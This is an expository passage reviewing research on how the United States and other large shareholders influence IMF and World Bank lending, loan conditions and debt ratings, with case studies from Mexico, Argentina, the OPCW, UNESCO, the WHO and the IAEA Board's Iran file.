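Loans may also influence votes. Dreher and Sturm studied 188 countries from 1970 to 2008 and found that those with IMF programmes at ordinary interest rates voted more often with the average member of the Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies, but found no such effect on voting with the United States. If loans can change votes, a correlation between the two does not prove that the IMF was rewarding countries that were already friendly.

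Countries friendly to the United States may also need different programmes. A government that agrees with Washington about foreign policy may agree with it about markets too. If it has already made the reforms that the Fund would otherwise require, its loan will carry fewer conditions even without favouritism.

### Who gets a loan

Thacker (1999), in *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, studied developing countries from 1985 to 1994. He looked only at the ten to fifteen UN General Assembly votes a year that the US State Department had named as important, and scored each country from 0, if it never agreed with the United States, to 1, if it always did. How close a country usually was to the United States made no significant difference to its chance of a loan, once he allowed for the time since it had last borrowed. But a country that moved closer by switching one vote in ten to the American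 side raised its odds of getting a loan the next year by about a third.

Thacker also calculated the chance of an IMF loan for a country that was average in everything but its agreement with the United States. The chance was 21 percent if the country moved from never agreeing to agreeing half the time, 15 percent if it had always agreed and continued to do so, and 8 percent if it slipped from always agreeing to agreeing three quarters of the time.

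Some studies find that favours go to states that do not usually side with Washington. One explanation is that these states can still be won over, while loyal allies have little more to offer. The same logic would explain why the World Bank lent more to unfriendly Security Council members that voted with the United States.

A government that changes its foreign policy often changes its economic policy too. One of Thacker's examples is Argentina, which had one of the most anti-American voting records in the UN General Assembly in 1990 and voted much like Turkey, a NATO member, a year later. The same government was also selling state companies and opening the country to trade, and the IMF would have welcomed both however Argentina voted.

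Barro and Lee (2003), in *IMF Programs*, studied 130 countries over five-year periods from 1975 to 1999. Countries that voted more often with the United States, or traded more with it, spent more of their time in IMF programmes. So did countries with larger quotas and those with more of their citizens among the Fund's economists. Unlike Thacker, they used all recorded Assembly votes and found that a country's usual voting position mattered. The two studies cover different years and countries and define alignment differently, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the disagreement.

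Studying membership of the Security Council avoids some of these problems, because a country's term begins and ends on a fixed schedule. *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2006) used data on 191 countries from 1951 to 2004 and found that a seat raised a country's probability of being in an IMF programme by about 20 percent.

One example of possible vote buying is Tanzania, which had made no arrangement with the IMF since its independence in 1961. It ran for the UN Security Council in the autumn of 1974, received a small IMF loan that year and another in 1975, and then agreed on a third. Throughout 1975 it voted with the United States, Britain, France and Japan on every resolution that passed. In 1976 it supported three resolutions on which the United States abstained, two of them condemning South African attacks on its neighbours,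 and the IMF never paid out the third loan. These events are consistent with vote buying, but the first two loans came from a special facility that imposed almost no conditions on any borrower. Barro and Lee also note that governments sometimes choose not to draw the money they have been promised, so the IMF may not have withheld the third loan.

Copelovitch and Powers found no effect of a Council seat on whether a country started a new programme between 1974 and 2014. This does not quite contradict the earlier result, because a country in a three-year programme counts as a participant in each year but as a new borrower only once. A seat could therefore help a country stay in a programme without helping it start one. Still, the evidence on access is less settled than the 20 percent figure suggests.

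### How much the Fund lends

Barro and Lee estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in voting with the United States raised a country's outstanding IMF loans by 0.22 percent of its GDP. A one-standard-deviation increase in trade with the United States raised them by 0.25 percent. These effects are large compared with the average debt of 0.7 percent of GDP among countries that owed the Fund anything. But the statistical model treats the many countries with no loans as having a hypothetical demand below zero, so the effect on actual lending is smaller than these figures. The estimate for voting is significant only at the 10 percent level.

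The link between voting with the United States and receiving larger IMF loans weakened further when Barro and Lee added votes with France, Germany and the United Kingdom to the model. Agreement with the European countries then predicted larger loans, while agreement with the United States no longer had a clear effect of its own. Countries that vote with the United States also tend to vote with the Europeans, so the two influences are hard to separate.

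Mark Copelovitch developed this point further in his 2010 research, which he and Powers summarize. He studied the five largest shareholders together, adding Japan to the four countries above. Between 1983 and 2003, their levels of voting agreement with borrowers were correlated at 0.75 to 0.94, so a country close to one of the five was usually close to all of them. Their joint interest is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for a large loan as American interest alone.

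Most other results on loan size show no effect of political alignment. Oatley and Yackee found in 2004 that closer American allies received larger loans, but Dreher and colleagues point out that this result depends partly on how the model is set up. They found that a Council seat had no effect on loan size, and Copelovitch and Powers found no effect for either a seat or UN votes.

### How many conditions it sets

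Early studies of conditions had to rely on the letters that borrowing governments send to the Fund, many of which were secret until 1999. Dreher and Jensen used such letters in 2007 and found that countries that voted with the United States had fewer conditions, especially before elections. But they counted binding and non-binding conditions together. According to *IMF conditionality and the economic exposure of its shareholders* (Breen 2012), when the two looked at binding conditions alone, neither politics nor economics explained how many a country had.

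In *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013) used the Fund's own database of 314 loan arrangements with 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. They compared the conditions set for countries on the Security Council with those set for other countries, counting the year of election as part of the term. The database has 22,810 entries because it lists a condition again each time the Fund reviews it, usually every quarter, so they divided each arrangement's total by the number of quarters it lasted. Like Kuziemko and Werker in their study of aid, they allowed for permanent differences between countries. They also controlled for debt, foreign reserves, recent elections, American aid and the size of the IMF loan. The last two matter because Council members receive more aid from elsewhere, so they might get fewer conditions because they borrow less from the Fund.

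Council members had about two and a half fewer conditions per quarter than other countries, a reduction of roughly 30 percent from the programme average of about eight. The version with the most controls gave a range of 2.7 to 3.1 fewer conditions, which looks too precise. Without controls, Council members averaged 6.6 conditions and other countries 8.3, and the reported significance level implies a range of about 0.3 to 3 fewer. The direction of the effect is therefore much better established than its size.

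The effect also varied with the kind of condition and loan.

| | Difference for Council members | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior actions | Fewer | Holds with every set of controls |
| Performance criteria | Fewer | Loses significance with the full controls, perhaps because they leave fewer cases |
| Structural benchmarks | Fewer | Appears only after allowing for recent elections |
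| Number of policy areas covered | No clear difference | Narrower for performance criteria alone, by about 20 percent |
| Programmes for the poorest countries | Fewer conditions | Holds throughout |
| Ordinary loans to other countries | Fewer conditions | Significant only in the simplest version |

Council members had fewer conditions on debt, the balance of payments, government borrowing and domestic prices, but more on the public sector. Dreher and colleagues suggest that governments may accept public-sector conditions because it is easier to hide a failure to comply with them. This is a guess, but it shows why the total number of conditions can be misleading.

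The result for policy areas does not fit well with earlier work by the political scientist Randall Stone. In 2008 he found that the United States intervened on behalf of countries it favoured to narrow the range of policies that the Fund tried to change. If Council members receive the same kind of favour, their programmes should cover fewer policy areas overall, but they do not.

Zimbabwe is one of two cases in Dreher and colleagues' account that are less clear than the averages. It was on the Council in 1992, when it was negotiating a loan and the United States wanted its vote on two resolutions about Iraq. The journalist John Pilger reported that Zimbabwe was threatened with extra IMF conditions. It voted yes both times and had to complete only two prior actions, compared with an average of eight, but the rest of its programme was ordinary. John Bolton, then the State Department official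 responsible for international organizations, confirmed that the United States had applied political pressure over important resolutions but did not recall using the IMF to do it.

As a member of the UN Security Council in 1997 and 1998, Kenya voted with the United States, Britain and France on 126 of 127 resolutions. Its IMF programme at the time averaged two conditions per quarter, compared with 3.75 to 5.25 in its programmes from other years. But the IMF approved the programme in March 1996, seven months before Kenya won its seat, and suspended lending in July 1997 because of corruption. The average may therefore be low partly because some reviews never took place.

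### What a count leaves out

A simple count of conditions treats a demand to close a large budget deficit and a demand to install new customs software as equal. Copelovitch and Powers partly addressed this with a weighted count of conditions from 1980 to 2014. Council members had about nine fewer weighted conditions in most versions of their model, although the difference was smaller and not significant in one set of results. Their paper is otherwise sceptical of American influence, so this result usefully supports the finding about Council members.

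Governments may also not always want fewer conditions. Luongo (2025), in *Small State Influence at the IMF Executive Board*, studied two groups of African countries that take turns on the Fund's board in a fixed order. While a country held a seat, it had about four more conditions a year than countries that did not. The increase was largest for conditions that weakened organized labour and for those that made a programme more popular, such as green or anti-poverty measures. There was no significant increase in the spending cuts and market reforms that the United States usually favours.

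Luongo concludes that governments on the board used their influence to add conditions they wanted, so that the Fund would take the blame for unpopular ones and lend its authority to the rest. He concedes that the total number of conditions alone could also be explained by powerful states putting pressure on the country holding the seat. But if he is right, a higher count can be a sign of influence, and the lower count for Council members is weaker evidence of favouritism than it first appears. The kinds of condition Council members avoided reduce this concern, since few governments would ask for stricter limits on their own borrowing.

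### Whether it punishes breaches

The Fund can help a government friendly to the United States by setting light conditions, or by setting strict ones and continuing to pay when the government ignores them. Stone found in 2002, and again in a 2004 study of Africa, that the Fund punished governments less severely for breaking their conditions if they received more American aid. He concluded that the United States "does indeed call the shots at the IMF" (quoted in Dreher and colleagues, 2006).

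US aid has an advantage over UN votes as a measure of a country's importance to the United States, because the United States has to decide that the country is worth the money. But aid can also help a government meet the IMF's conditions again, which would shorten its punishment without any political favoritism. Kenya lost its IMF loan while it was on the UN Security Council and voting with the Western powers almost every time, so political usefulness does not guarantee leniency.

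The Fund seems to punish all countries only mildly. Thacker found that a country's odds of getting a new loan were about one and a half times as high if the Fund had cancelled one of its earlier programmes. He warns that this may only mean that countries that have borrowed before are more likely to ask again, but there is still little sign of a lasting penalty.

The number of conditions on a loan and the Fund's treatment of breaches are also connected. A country with three binding conditions has fewer chances to fail than a country with fifteen, so a friendly government may seem to comply well because the Fund asked little of it. And if an ally expects waivers, it has less reason to bargain over conditions. Studies that look only at the number of conditions, or only at the treatment of breaches, may therefore miss some favouritism.

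### Replacing UN votes with other measures

Copelovitch and Powers tested how much the usual findings depend on using UN votes to measure alignment. They measured a country's distance from the United States in three other ways: by the treaties it had joined, the international organizations it belonged to, and its membership of organizations that can settle disputes or enforce their decisions. Their largest sample had 5,738 observations, each covering one country in one year. The table shows how outcomes differed when a country was one standard deviation further from the United States.

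| Measure of distance | Chance of a new programme | Size of the loan | Weighted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN votes | 3.4 points lower | No clear effect | About 10 more |
| Treaties | 5.7 points higher | About 60% larger | About 10 more |
| International organizations | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Organizations with powers of enforcement | No clear effect | No clear effect | About 26 more |

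If political alignment is measured by which treaties countries join, those far from the United States get more and larger IMF loans, the opposite of what most researchers expect. Copelovitch and Powers prefer treaties to UN votes because joining a treaty is a lasting commitment. But the United States has stayed out of many treaties that most countries have joined, such as the convention on the law of the sea. A country can therefore appear far from the United States because it joins treaties readily, as many American allies do. The treaty result is weak evidence that the Fund favours Washington's opponents, though it is a good reason to distrust any single measure of alignment.

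The results for loan conditions are more robust. On three of the four measures, countries politically further from the United States faced more conditions. However, distance from the average of the five largest shareholders gave similar results, except that the UN voting measure was no longer significant. The data therefore suggest that countries aligned with the largest shareholders get easier programmes, but they do not establish that the United States is responsible.

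### Banks, other shareholders and staff

Breen proposes that the large shareholders are protecting their banks and exporters. If a borrower misses a binding condition, the Fund stops paying out the loan and the country may default on its private debts. Foreign banks that have lent it money therefore want few binding conditions. Some IMF money goes to repaying these banks. Under Ghana's 1983 programme, the loan went to the Bank of England, which passed it on to Standard Chartered, a British bank, to repay a short-term debt.

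Breen counted the binding conditions in 641 letters from 87 countries between 1997 and 2006, and measured how much business each of the IMF's five largest shareholders had with the borrower. Programmes had 14.6 percent fewer binding conditions when the most exposed shareholder's banks had one standard deviation more at stake, and 12 percent fewer for the same increase among exporters. They also had 6.5 percent fewer conditions for each additional $52 million in American military aid, so commercial interests do not entirely replace the political explanation. The bank results cover only about 30 countries because lending data were missing for many others.

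Banks do not always want lenient programmes. In a draft paper, *Lobbying for Conditionality*, Park and Stone matched American lobbying records with IMF conditions. When financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, later programmes contained more conditions that suited banks. Programmes had fewer conditions of all kinds when the firms lobbied on everything at once, as they tend to do in a major crisis. Park and Stone think the urgency of a rescue weakens the Fund's bargaining position, even though the banks never ask for leniency as such.

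The Fund's staff may also favour some countries. In Barro and Lee's data, countries with more citizens among the Fund's economists received more and larger loans. The Fund normally keeps economists from working on their home countries, but Barro and Lee argue that colleagues still ask for their views and that governments can get inside information from them. They found little sign that the Fund hired more people from a country because it had lent there. Breen tested whether staff ease conditions to lend more before a review of the Fund's budget, and found no evidence that they do.

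### Mexico in 1995

Mexico devalued its currency in December 1994 and soon risked running out of foreign currency. The United States had just begun a free trade agreement with Mexico, and U.S. banks had lent heavily there. The Clinton administration proposed a $40 billion rescue, but Congress resisted, and the Treasury could find only $20 billion from a fund it controlled. The IMF then approved its largest loan up to that time, $17.8 billion, or 688 percent of Mexico's quota.

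Barro and Lee report that the US government was in such a hurry that the Fund's directors got less than the usual minimum notice before they met. Some European directors abstained in protest, but this did not stop the loan.

Stone treats Mexico as a case in which the United States decided the size and main conditions of a loan despite the doubts of other large members. Copelovitch and Powers see a dispute over who should pay. The Europeans also wanted a rescue, but with more American money and less from the Fund. On this reading, the Europeans gave way because Congress had shown that the United States would not pay more, and because a smaller package might have failed.

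The size of Mexico's 1995 loan does not by itself show special treatment, because stopping payments crises is the Fund's central purpose, and in December 1997 it lent South Korea 1,757 percent of its quota. The short notice is better evidence, because the Fund broke with its ordinary procedure at American insistence. But in 1989 the Fund had postponed a 40 percent increase that Mexico requested in an existing loan. Britain and Germany opposed the increase, although the United States strongly supported it. Mexico was just as close a neighbour of the United States then, so the danger of a wider financial collapse in 1995 probably explains at least part of the difference.

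### Argentina in 2001 and 2025

Argentina shows how more than one explanation can fit the same loan. In 2001 the Fund increased its support for Argentina shortly before the country's economy collapsed. Stone attributes the Fund's lending in 2000 and 2001 to American pressure. Michael Mussa, who ran the Fund's research department until the summer of 2001, said that the Fund had seen the collapse coming, and he blamed economists who had grown too close to the government they were advising. Both explanations could be true, since the staff and a powerful member have no reason to restrain each other when both want the lending to continue.

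In April 2025 the Fund approved another $20 billion for Argentina, which was already its largest debtor, and paid $12 billion of it at once. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, was one of President Trump's closest foreign allies. By the first review that summer, Argentina had missed its target for foreign reserves. The Board granted a waiver and released another $2 billion.

The IMF's leniency towards Argentina under Javier Milei looks less like favouritism when compared with its treatment of the previous government, which was not especially close to Washington. In 2022 the Fund agreed to lend that government $44 billion, mainly so that it could repay an earlier IMF loan, and waived missed targets in that programme too. Milei had also turned a budget deficit into a surplus before he received his loan, which the Fund would have valued in any borrower. The size of Argentina's debt explains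 the leniency towards both governments at least as well as friendship with Trump does, because the Fund had a great deal to lose if Argentina stopped paying.

The clearest American favour came from outside the Fund. In October 2025, shortly before Argentina's legislative elections, the US Treasury arranged a $20 billion currency swap and bought pesos to support their value. Trump said that the United States would not be generous if Milei lost. Because the money was American, Washington could attach a political condition without the Fund's approval. Copelovitch and Powers argue that such support can also lead to easier IMF terms without any pressure on the Board, because a country with a rich backer needs less from the Fund and is more likely to repay it.

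## Influence that does not pass through the vote

In *Controlling Institutions*, Stone (2011) argues that the United States can control the IMF with only about 17 percent of the votes because international organizations run on two sets of rules. Written rules, such as voting rights and lending criteria, govern ordinary business. Unwritten rules let the most powerful state take temporary control when it has a great deal at stake, and the other members tolerate this as long as it is rare.

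### A bargain about exceptions

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone 2013) distinguishes three kinds of power. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get a result outside the normal channels, for example by lobbying an organization's head before a proposal reaches the board. Structural power comes from a state having a good alternative to the organization, especially if using it would hurt the other members.

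A state with a good alternative to membership cannot credibly promise to obey rules that would badly damage its interests, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states can make that promise, since leaving would hurt them more. Stone argues that this allows an exchange over time, in which the powerful state gets its way when its interests are most intense and weaker states get a larger formal say in ordinary business than their strength would justify. This unwritten exchange lasts only while weaker members prefer belonging to leaving, so the powerful state has to intervene sparingly.

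A simple inequality illustrates this restraint, though it is not Stone's own model. Suppose that the dominant member can abuse the organization once for a gain of G, after which the others stop cooperating for good. Their cooperation is worth V to it in each period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values the next period compared with the present one. The cooperation it would lose is then worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δV/(1−δ). The dominant member restrains itself if

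G ≤ δV/(1−δ)

With V = 10 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 9/0.1 = 90, so the member would pass up a gain of 80 but take a gain of 100. If its government expects to lose office soon and δ falls to 0.5, the limit drops to 10. If δ stays at 0.9 but the member builds an alternative that replaces half of what the organization gives it, V falls to 5 and the limit to 45.

The real limit is probably lower than the formula implies. A country that urgently needs a loan can hardly stop cooperating with the IMF, so the dominant member risks losing only part of V. Stone's exceptions cover gains above the limit, where the other members let the dominant member have its way because they would otherwise lose its participation altogether.

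Stone (2008) reports in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* that people inside the Fund often call the United States the "G1". He studied six financial crises between 1995 and 2001 for the Fund's evaluation office, which gave him access to confidential files. In each crisis, the Fund waived its normal lending limit of 300 percent of a country's quota. Large shareholders then settled the size of the loan informally, usually in a conference call among deputy finance ministers of the G7. The United States played a central part every time. The Fund's management took a programme to the Board only after making sure it had enough support.

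*IMF Governance and Financial Crises with Systemic Importance* provides the most direct evidence for Stone's theory, but outsiders cannot check it because the full study remains confidential. Stone also found that in most of the six crises, American preferences differed little from those of the other G7 countries or from the Fund's own strategy. In those cases, the United States could lead the decision without pulling the Fund away from its purpose.

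Directors who disagree with the United States mostly abstain instead of voting against it, according to a report by PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, on Stone's book talk. They may be deferring to American power, or they may not care enough about a distant borrower to start a quarrel. Luongo adds that small states get something in return for going along. African governments that had recently entered an IMF programme while holding a Board seat were more popular, and did better in elections, than those that entered one without a seat.

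Other scholars doubt that power explains every unwritten rule. European Union governments often depart from the treaties' voting procedures, and the political scientist Mareike Kleine attributes this to a wish to accommodate any member facing serious political trouble at home. Her study appeared in a journal issue on the subject that Stone edited. Informal influence can also reduce favouritism. Another study in the issue found that the World Bank showed less favouritism toward the developing countries on its board after reforms that the United States and other donors had promoted behind the scenes.

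### Staff who know what the largest shareholder wants

A dominant member does not need to intervene if the staff already do what it would ask. *Pleasing the Principal* (Clark and Dolan 2020) looks for this at the World Bank, in loans from 2005 to 2018 that support a government's general budget in return for reforms. It compares the number of reforms each government had to complete before the Board would approve its loan with how far the borrower's votes in the UN General Assembly differed from those of the United States.

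When a country's votes moved one standard deviation further from those of the United States than usual, its loans carried about 5 percent more conditions and covered 10 percent more policy areas. Staff aimed for ten or eleven conditions per loan before 2012 and seven or eight afterwards, so 5 percent is about half a condition. Loans to the countries that voted least like the United States had 30 percent more conditions, or two to three more per loan, than loans to those that voted most like it, and covered about 60 percent more policy areas.

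Clark and Dolan doubt that governments bargained for these concessions. Countries on the Security Council have valuable votes to trade, and they get fewer conditions at the IMF, but Clark and Dolan found no such effect at the Bank. The officials they interviewed could not recall asking, or being asked, to weaken a loan's conditions. Staff may instead favour countries friendly to the United States to protect the Bank's funding, since donors renew the money for its poorest borrowers every three years. Or staff may share the US government's outlook. Americans made up a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, while Indians, the next largest group, made up 6 percent. A third possibility is that staff only want their projects approved, as in the model of a development bank by Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*.

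The finding about policy areas is firmer than the one about the number of conditions. The second finding loses statistical significance when Clark and Dolan leave out cases with missing data, which are over 40 percent of the total, or when they allow for differences between years. Countries that received more American aid did not get easier conditions, although aid should also be a sign that Washington values them. The interviews are weak support for the explanation. Clark and Dolan take officials' surprise at the result as a sign that the bias is indirect or unconscious, but officials would be just as surprised if there were no bias.

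### Faster loans for friends

Bank staff also influence how quickly a project gets ready for approval. The Bank does not publish when it starts work on a project, so the economist Christopher Kilby estimated the date from the serial numbers that the Bank assigns in order. Graham (2013) summarizes the results in *The political economy of project preparation*. Voting with the United States on important UN resolutions could shorten preparation by 126 days, or 25 percent. A Security Council seat shortened it by 97 days, and a seat on the Bank's board by 52. Voting with the other G7 countries made little difference, which suggests that the favour came from the United States. The exact number of days is less certain because it is based on estimated starting dates.

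Kilby (2025) cites his own earlier research as showing that rushed preparation led to worse project results, so faster preparation, though a favour to the borrower's government, may harm its population.

Payments on loans the board has already approved show a similar pattern. Kersting and Kilby (2014), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, measured how long the Bank took to pay out the first quarter of each loan for 5,367 investment projects approved between 1984 and 2010. The average was 36 months. The table gives their estimates for governments one standard deviation closer to the United States than average, and one further away.

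| Government's UN votes | Months to pay out a quarter of the loan, no election near | Months with a competitive election in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the United States | 32.7 | 30.4 |
| Further from the United States | 39.6 | 41.9 |

Before elections, payments sped up for governments friendly to the United States and slowed down for the rest. Almost any government would like more money before an election, so if borrowers alone controlled the timing, payments should have sped up for both groups. Differences in administrative skill could explain why friendly governments get their money sooner in general, but not why their advantage grows before elections. Kersting and Kilby found no such pattern in loans for policy reform or in approvals of new projects. They argue that new projects take too long to prepare in time for an election and that reform loans can embarrass a government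 in front of its voters.

It is harder to tell whether anyone in Washington asked for this. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, re-examined four earlier studies and found that the signs of American influence came from years when the president's party did not control Congress. Staff who favoured friends of the United States out of habit or conviction would presumably do so whoever controlled Congress, so the result suggests that the administration deliberately requested at least some of the favours.

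### Judgment in debt ratings

The IMF and the World Bank jointly rate the risk that a poor country will be unable to pay its debts. Staff forecast the country's debt and compare it with fixed thresholds, for example 30 percent of GDP for a country with weak finances and 55 percent for one with strong finances. The comparison produces one of four ratings, from low risk to debt distress, but staff may overrule that rating.

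*Room for discretion* (Lang and Presbitero, 2018) uses internal data on every such assessment from December 2006 to January 2015 to identify cases where the official rating differed from the one the rules produced. Staff were more likely to improve the rating of a country that was politically aligned with the institutions' major shareholders. They did so mostly in election years and when the rules gave no clear answer. Few other studies of capture have such a good benchmark, because the institutions' own formula shows what rating each country would have received without discretion. However, the favoured countries were aligned with the major shareholders as a group, so the finding cannot be attributed to the United States alone.

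*The Geopolitics of Debt Sustainability Analysis* (Cheng, Rosendorff and Shim, 2025) extended the research from 377 assessments to 1,013, covering 78 countries up to 2024. Countries aligned with the United States had better ratings, more positive summaries and more optimistic debt forecasts than their economies seemed to justify. Countries aligned with China had worse ratings and more pessimistic forecasts. Cheng and colleagues control for economic conditions statistically instead of recalculating each rating from the rules, so an unmeasured risk could explain part of the difference. For example, some governments hide debts from the Fund, and staff would have good reason to be cautious if Chinese loans were harder to trace.

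Staff need some discretion because the formula is unreliable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the assessments miss crises in about a third of cases and raise false alarms in about a third. A better rating can lower the interest a country pays to private lenders, but the World Bank gives more of its help as grants to countries at high risk.

### Altered data in the Doing Business report

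The best-documented case of altered figures helped China, which then held less than 5 percent of the World Bank's votes. The Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2017 a draft of the next edition placed China 85th, down from 78th the year before. Chinese officials had complained about the country's ranking, and the Bank's management needed China's support to raise more capital from members. Staff changed some of China's data under pressure from senior managers, and the published report ranked it 78th again. In the 2020 edition, staff changed data so that Saudi Arabia replaced Jordan as the most improved economy.

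The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and ended the series when the firm reported in September 2021. The firm concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to its president, Jim Yong Kim, had applied pressure over China's ranking. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, denied any wrongdoing. The IMF's Board reviewed the evidence, found that it did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in office.

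The alterations are well established, but who was responsible for them is still disputed. Chinese officials complained, but WilmerHale did not show that they had asked for particular figures. Managers seem to have anticipated what an important contributor wanted, much as Clark and Dolan suspect staff do for the United States. Members agreed to the capital increase in April 2018, and nobody knows whether the ranking affected China's decision to support it.

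### The removal of José Bustani

Members can also put pressure on an agency by replacing its head. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites and verifies that states destroy their stockpiles. Members re-elected him unanimously in 2000 for a term lasting until 2005. In early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 percent of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded that he resign. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Iraqi membership would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country and complicated the American case for war.

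An American motion of no confidence in Bustani failed in the OPCW's Executive Council in March. The United States then called a special conference of all members, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so he was removed with the votes of fewer than half of the states taking part. The abstentions are consistent with Stone's account of members that disagree with the United States but do not want to oppose it openly.

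In 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies, ruled that Bustani's dismissal was unlawful and awarded him compensation. It reasoned that international officials would lose their independence if members could dismiss them at will. The ruling came too late to affect the OPCW's policy on Iraq, and Bustani did not return to his post. There is no doubt that the United States organized the removal, or that the removal broke the rules protecting the office. The motive is less certain because the United States had also complained about his management and the OPCW was short of money, partly due to late payments by members, including the United States.

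### Withheld dues

Article 17 of the UN Charter requires members to pay their share of the budget, but the UN cannot force them to. A member loses its vote in the General Assembly only when it owes as much as two years' dues. A large contributor can therefore withhold a lot of money before facing any penalty.

In 1985 the US Congress voted to reduce American payments unless the UN weighted votes on its budget by contribution. The General Assembly refused to change its voting rule, but in December 1986 it agreed that the committee that reviews the budget should decide by consensus, which let the United States hold up spending it opposed. In 1999 Congress offered to pay $926 million of what the United States owed if the UN lowered the American share of its costs. A year later the Assembly cut the maximum share of the regular budget that any member pays from 25 to 22 percent. The American media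 owner Ted Turner gave $34 million to cover the first year's shortfall.

Congress had published its terms in advance, and the UN then did much of what Congress asked, so the link between the withheld money and the concessions is clearer than in any of the statistical studies. But the concessions concerned how the UN raised and spent money, so they do not show that the United States could buy a particular political decision in the same way.

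UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, admitted Palestine in 2011 even though American law required an immediate end to US funding, which was 22 percent of the agency's budget. UNESCO cut its spending rather than reverse the decision. The United States lost its vote there in 2013, left at the end of 2018 and came back in 2023, when Palestine was still a member. The law prevented the American government from offering to restore the money in return for a smaller concession.

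### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization (WHO), and the departure took effect a year later. In July 2025 the administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO again at the end of 2026. In January 2026 Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 more international bodies and agreements, including the UN's climate convention.

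In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members cut its planned budget for the next two years by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, and agreed to raise their own dues by 20 percent. They did not try to keep the United States by offering it more control. The loss of money weakened the WHO, but so far there is little evidence that it shifted the organization's decisions towards American preferences.

Stone's theory offers a reason for this. He argues that the key to structural power is to avoid having to use it openly. A state that threatens to leave can bargain over what would make it stay. Once it leaves, it loses its vote and its access to the staff, and can offer only to return. In terms of the inequality, a government that leaves has decided that V, the value of the others' cooperation, is small, so the prospect of losing that cooperation does little to restrain it.

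The United States has stayed in the IMF, the World Bank and the Security Council, where it has a veto over at least some decisions, and left bodies such as the WHO and UNESCO, where it had one vote among nearly 200. This fits the idea that a dominant member stays where it has more control. But the administration also had specific complaints, such as the WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic and UNESCO's admission of Palestine. Malis and colleagues say growing staff expertise might explain American withdrawals from UN bodies, but they do not test whether it did.

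## The IAEA Board and the Iranian nuclear file

The United States has stayed in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), although it has only one of the 35 votes on the agency's Board of Governors and no veto. The Board's dispute with Iran is therefore a good test of how far a dominant member can steer an organization whose voting rules give it no advantage. From 2003 the United States wanted the Board to report Iran to the UN Security Council for hiding nuclear work. The Board did so in February 2006, and repeated much the same steps in 2025 and 2026.

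### Who sits on the Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten member states "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight world regions has no state among the ten, the Board adds that region's most advanced state. These rules fill 13 seats, and because the same states tend to remain the most advanced, the large nuclear powers sit on the Board almost permanently. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, 20 of them by regional quotas, such as five for Latin America and four for Africa.

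Most Board decisions need a majority of members present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a resolution passes if more members vote for it than against it. On the Shapley-Shubik index, each of the 35 members has 2.9 percent of the power, compared with 19.6 percent for a permanent member of the Security Council.

Poorer states worried about the designated seats from the start. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) describes the negotiations of 1955 and 1956, in which Burma feared a "monopoly" by some countries and India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial states would create a new "colonial situation". Belgium, then a large uranium producer, replied that the agency could not exist without the producers. The negotiators settled on a Board of 23 members, which later amendments expanded to 35.

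A further amendment, which the General Conference approved in 1999, would enlarge the Board to 43, but two thirds of the IAEA's members have yet to accept it, according to the IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI*. Some states cannot win a seat at all because they belong to no regional group. Edwards (2026) points out in *Regional Groupings and the Distribution of Political Power in International Organizations* that Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, was in this position until November 2025.

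### What the Board must do about a breach

Nearly every state has joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and sign safeguards agreements with the IAEA, under which they declare their nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and concluded its safeguards agreement in 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

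Under Article XII.C of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it "shall" call on the state to remedy the breach and "shall" report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance, but it does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for the report. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that the Board need not make a formal finding if it thinks the circumstances do not warrant one (Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*). A state under investigation can therefore avoid or delay a report without having a veto, if a majority of the Board 
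makes no finding or makes one and postpones the report.

### From the discovery to the finding

In November 2003 the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had "concealed many aspects of its nuclear activities" and had breached its safeguards agreement. Much of the hidden work concerned enrichment, which raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium, while a uranium bomb needs a much higher concentration of uranium-235. Iran had used 1.6 kilograms of undeclared uranium gas to test centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. It had also used about 400 kilograms each of two other uranium compounds in undeclared experiments.

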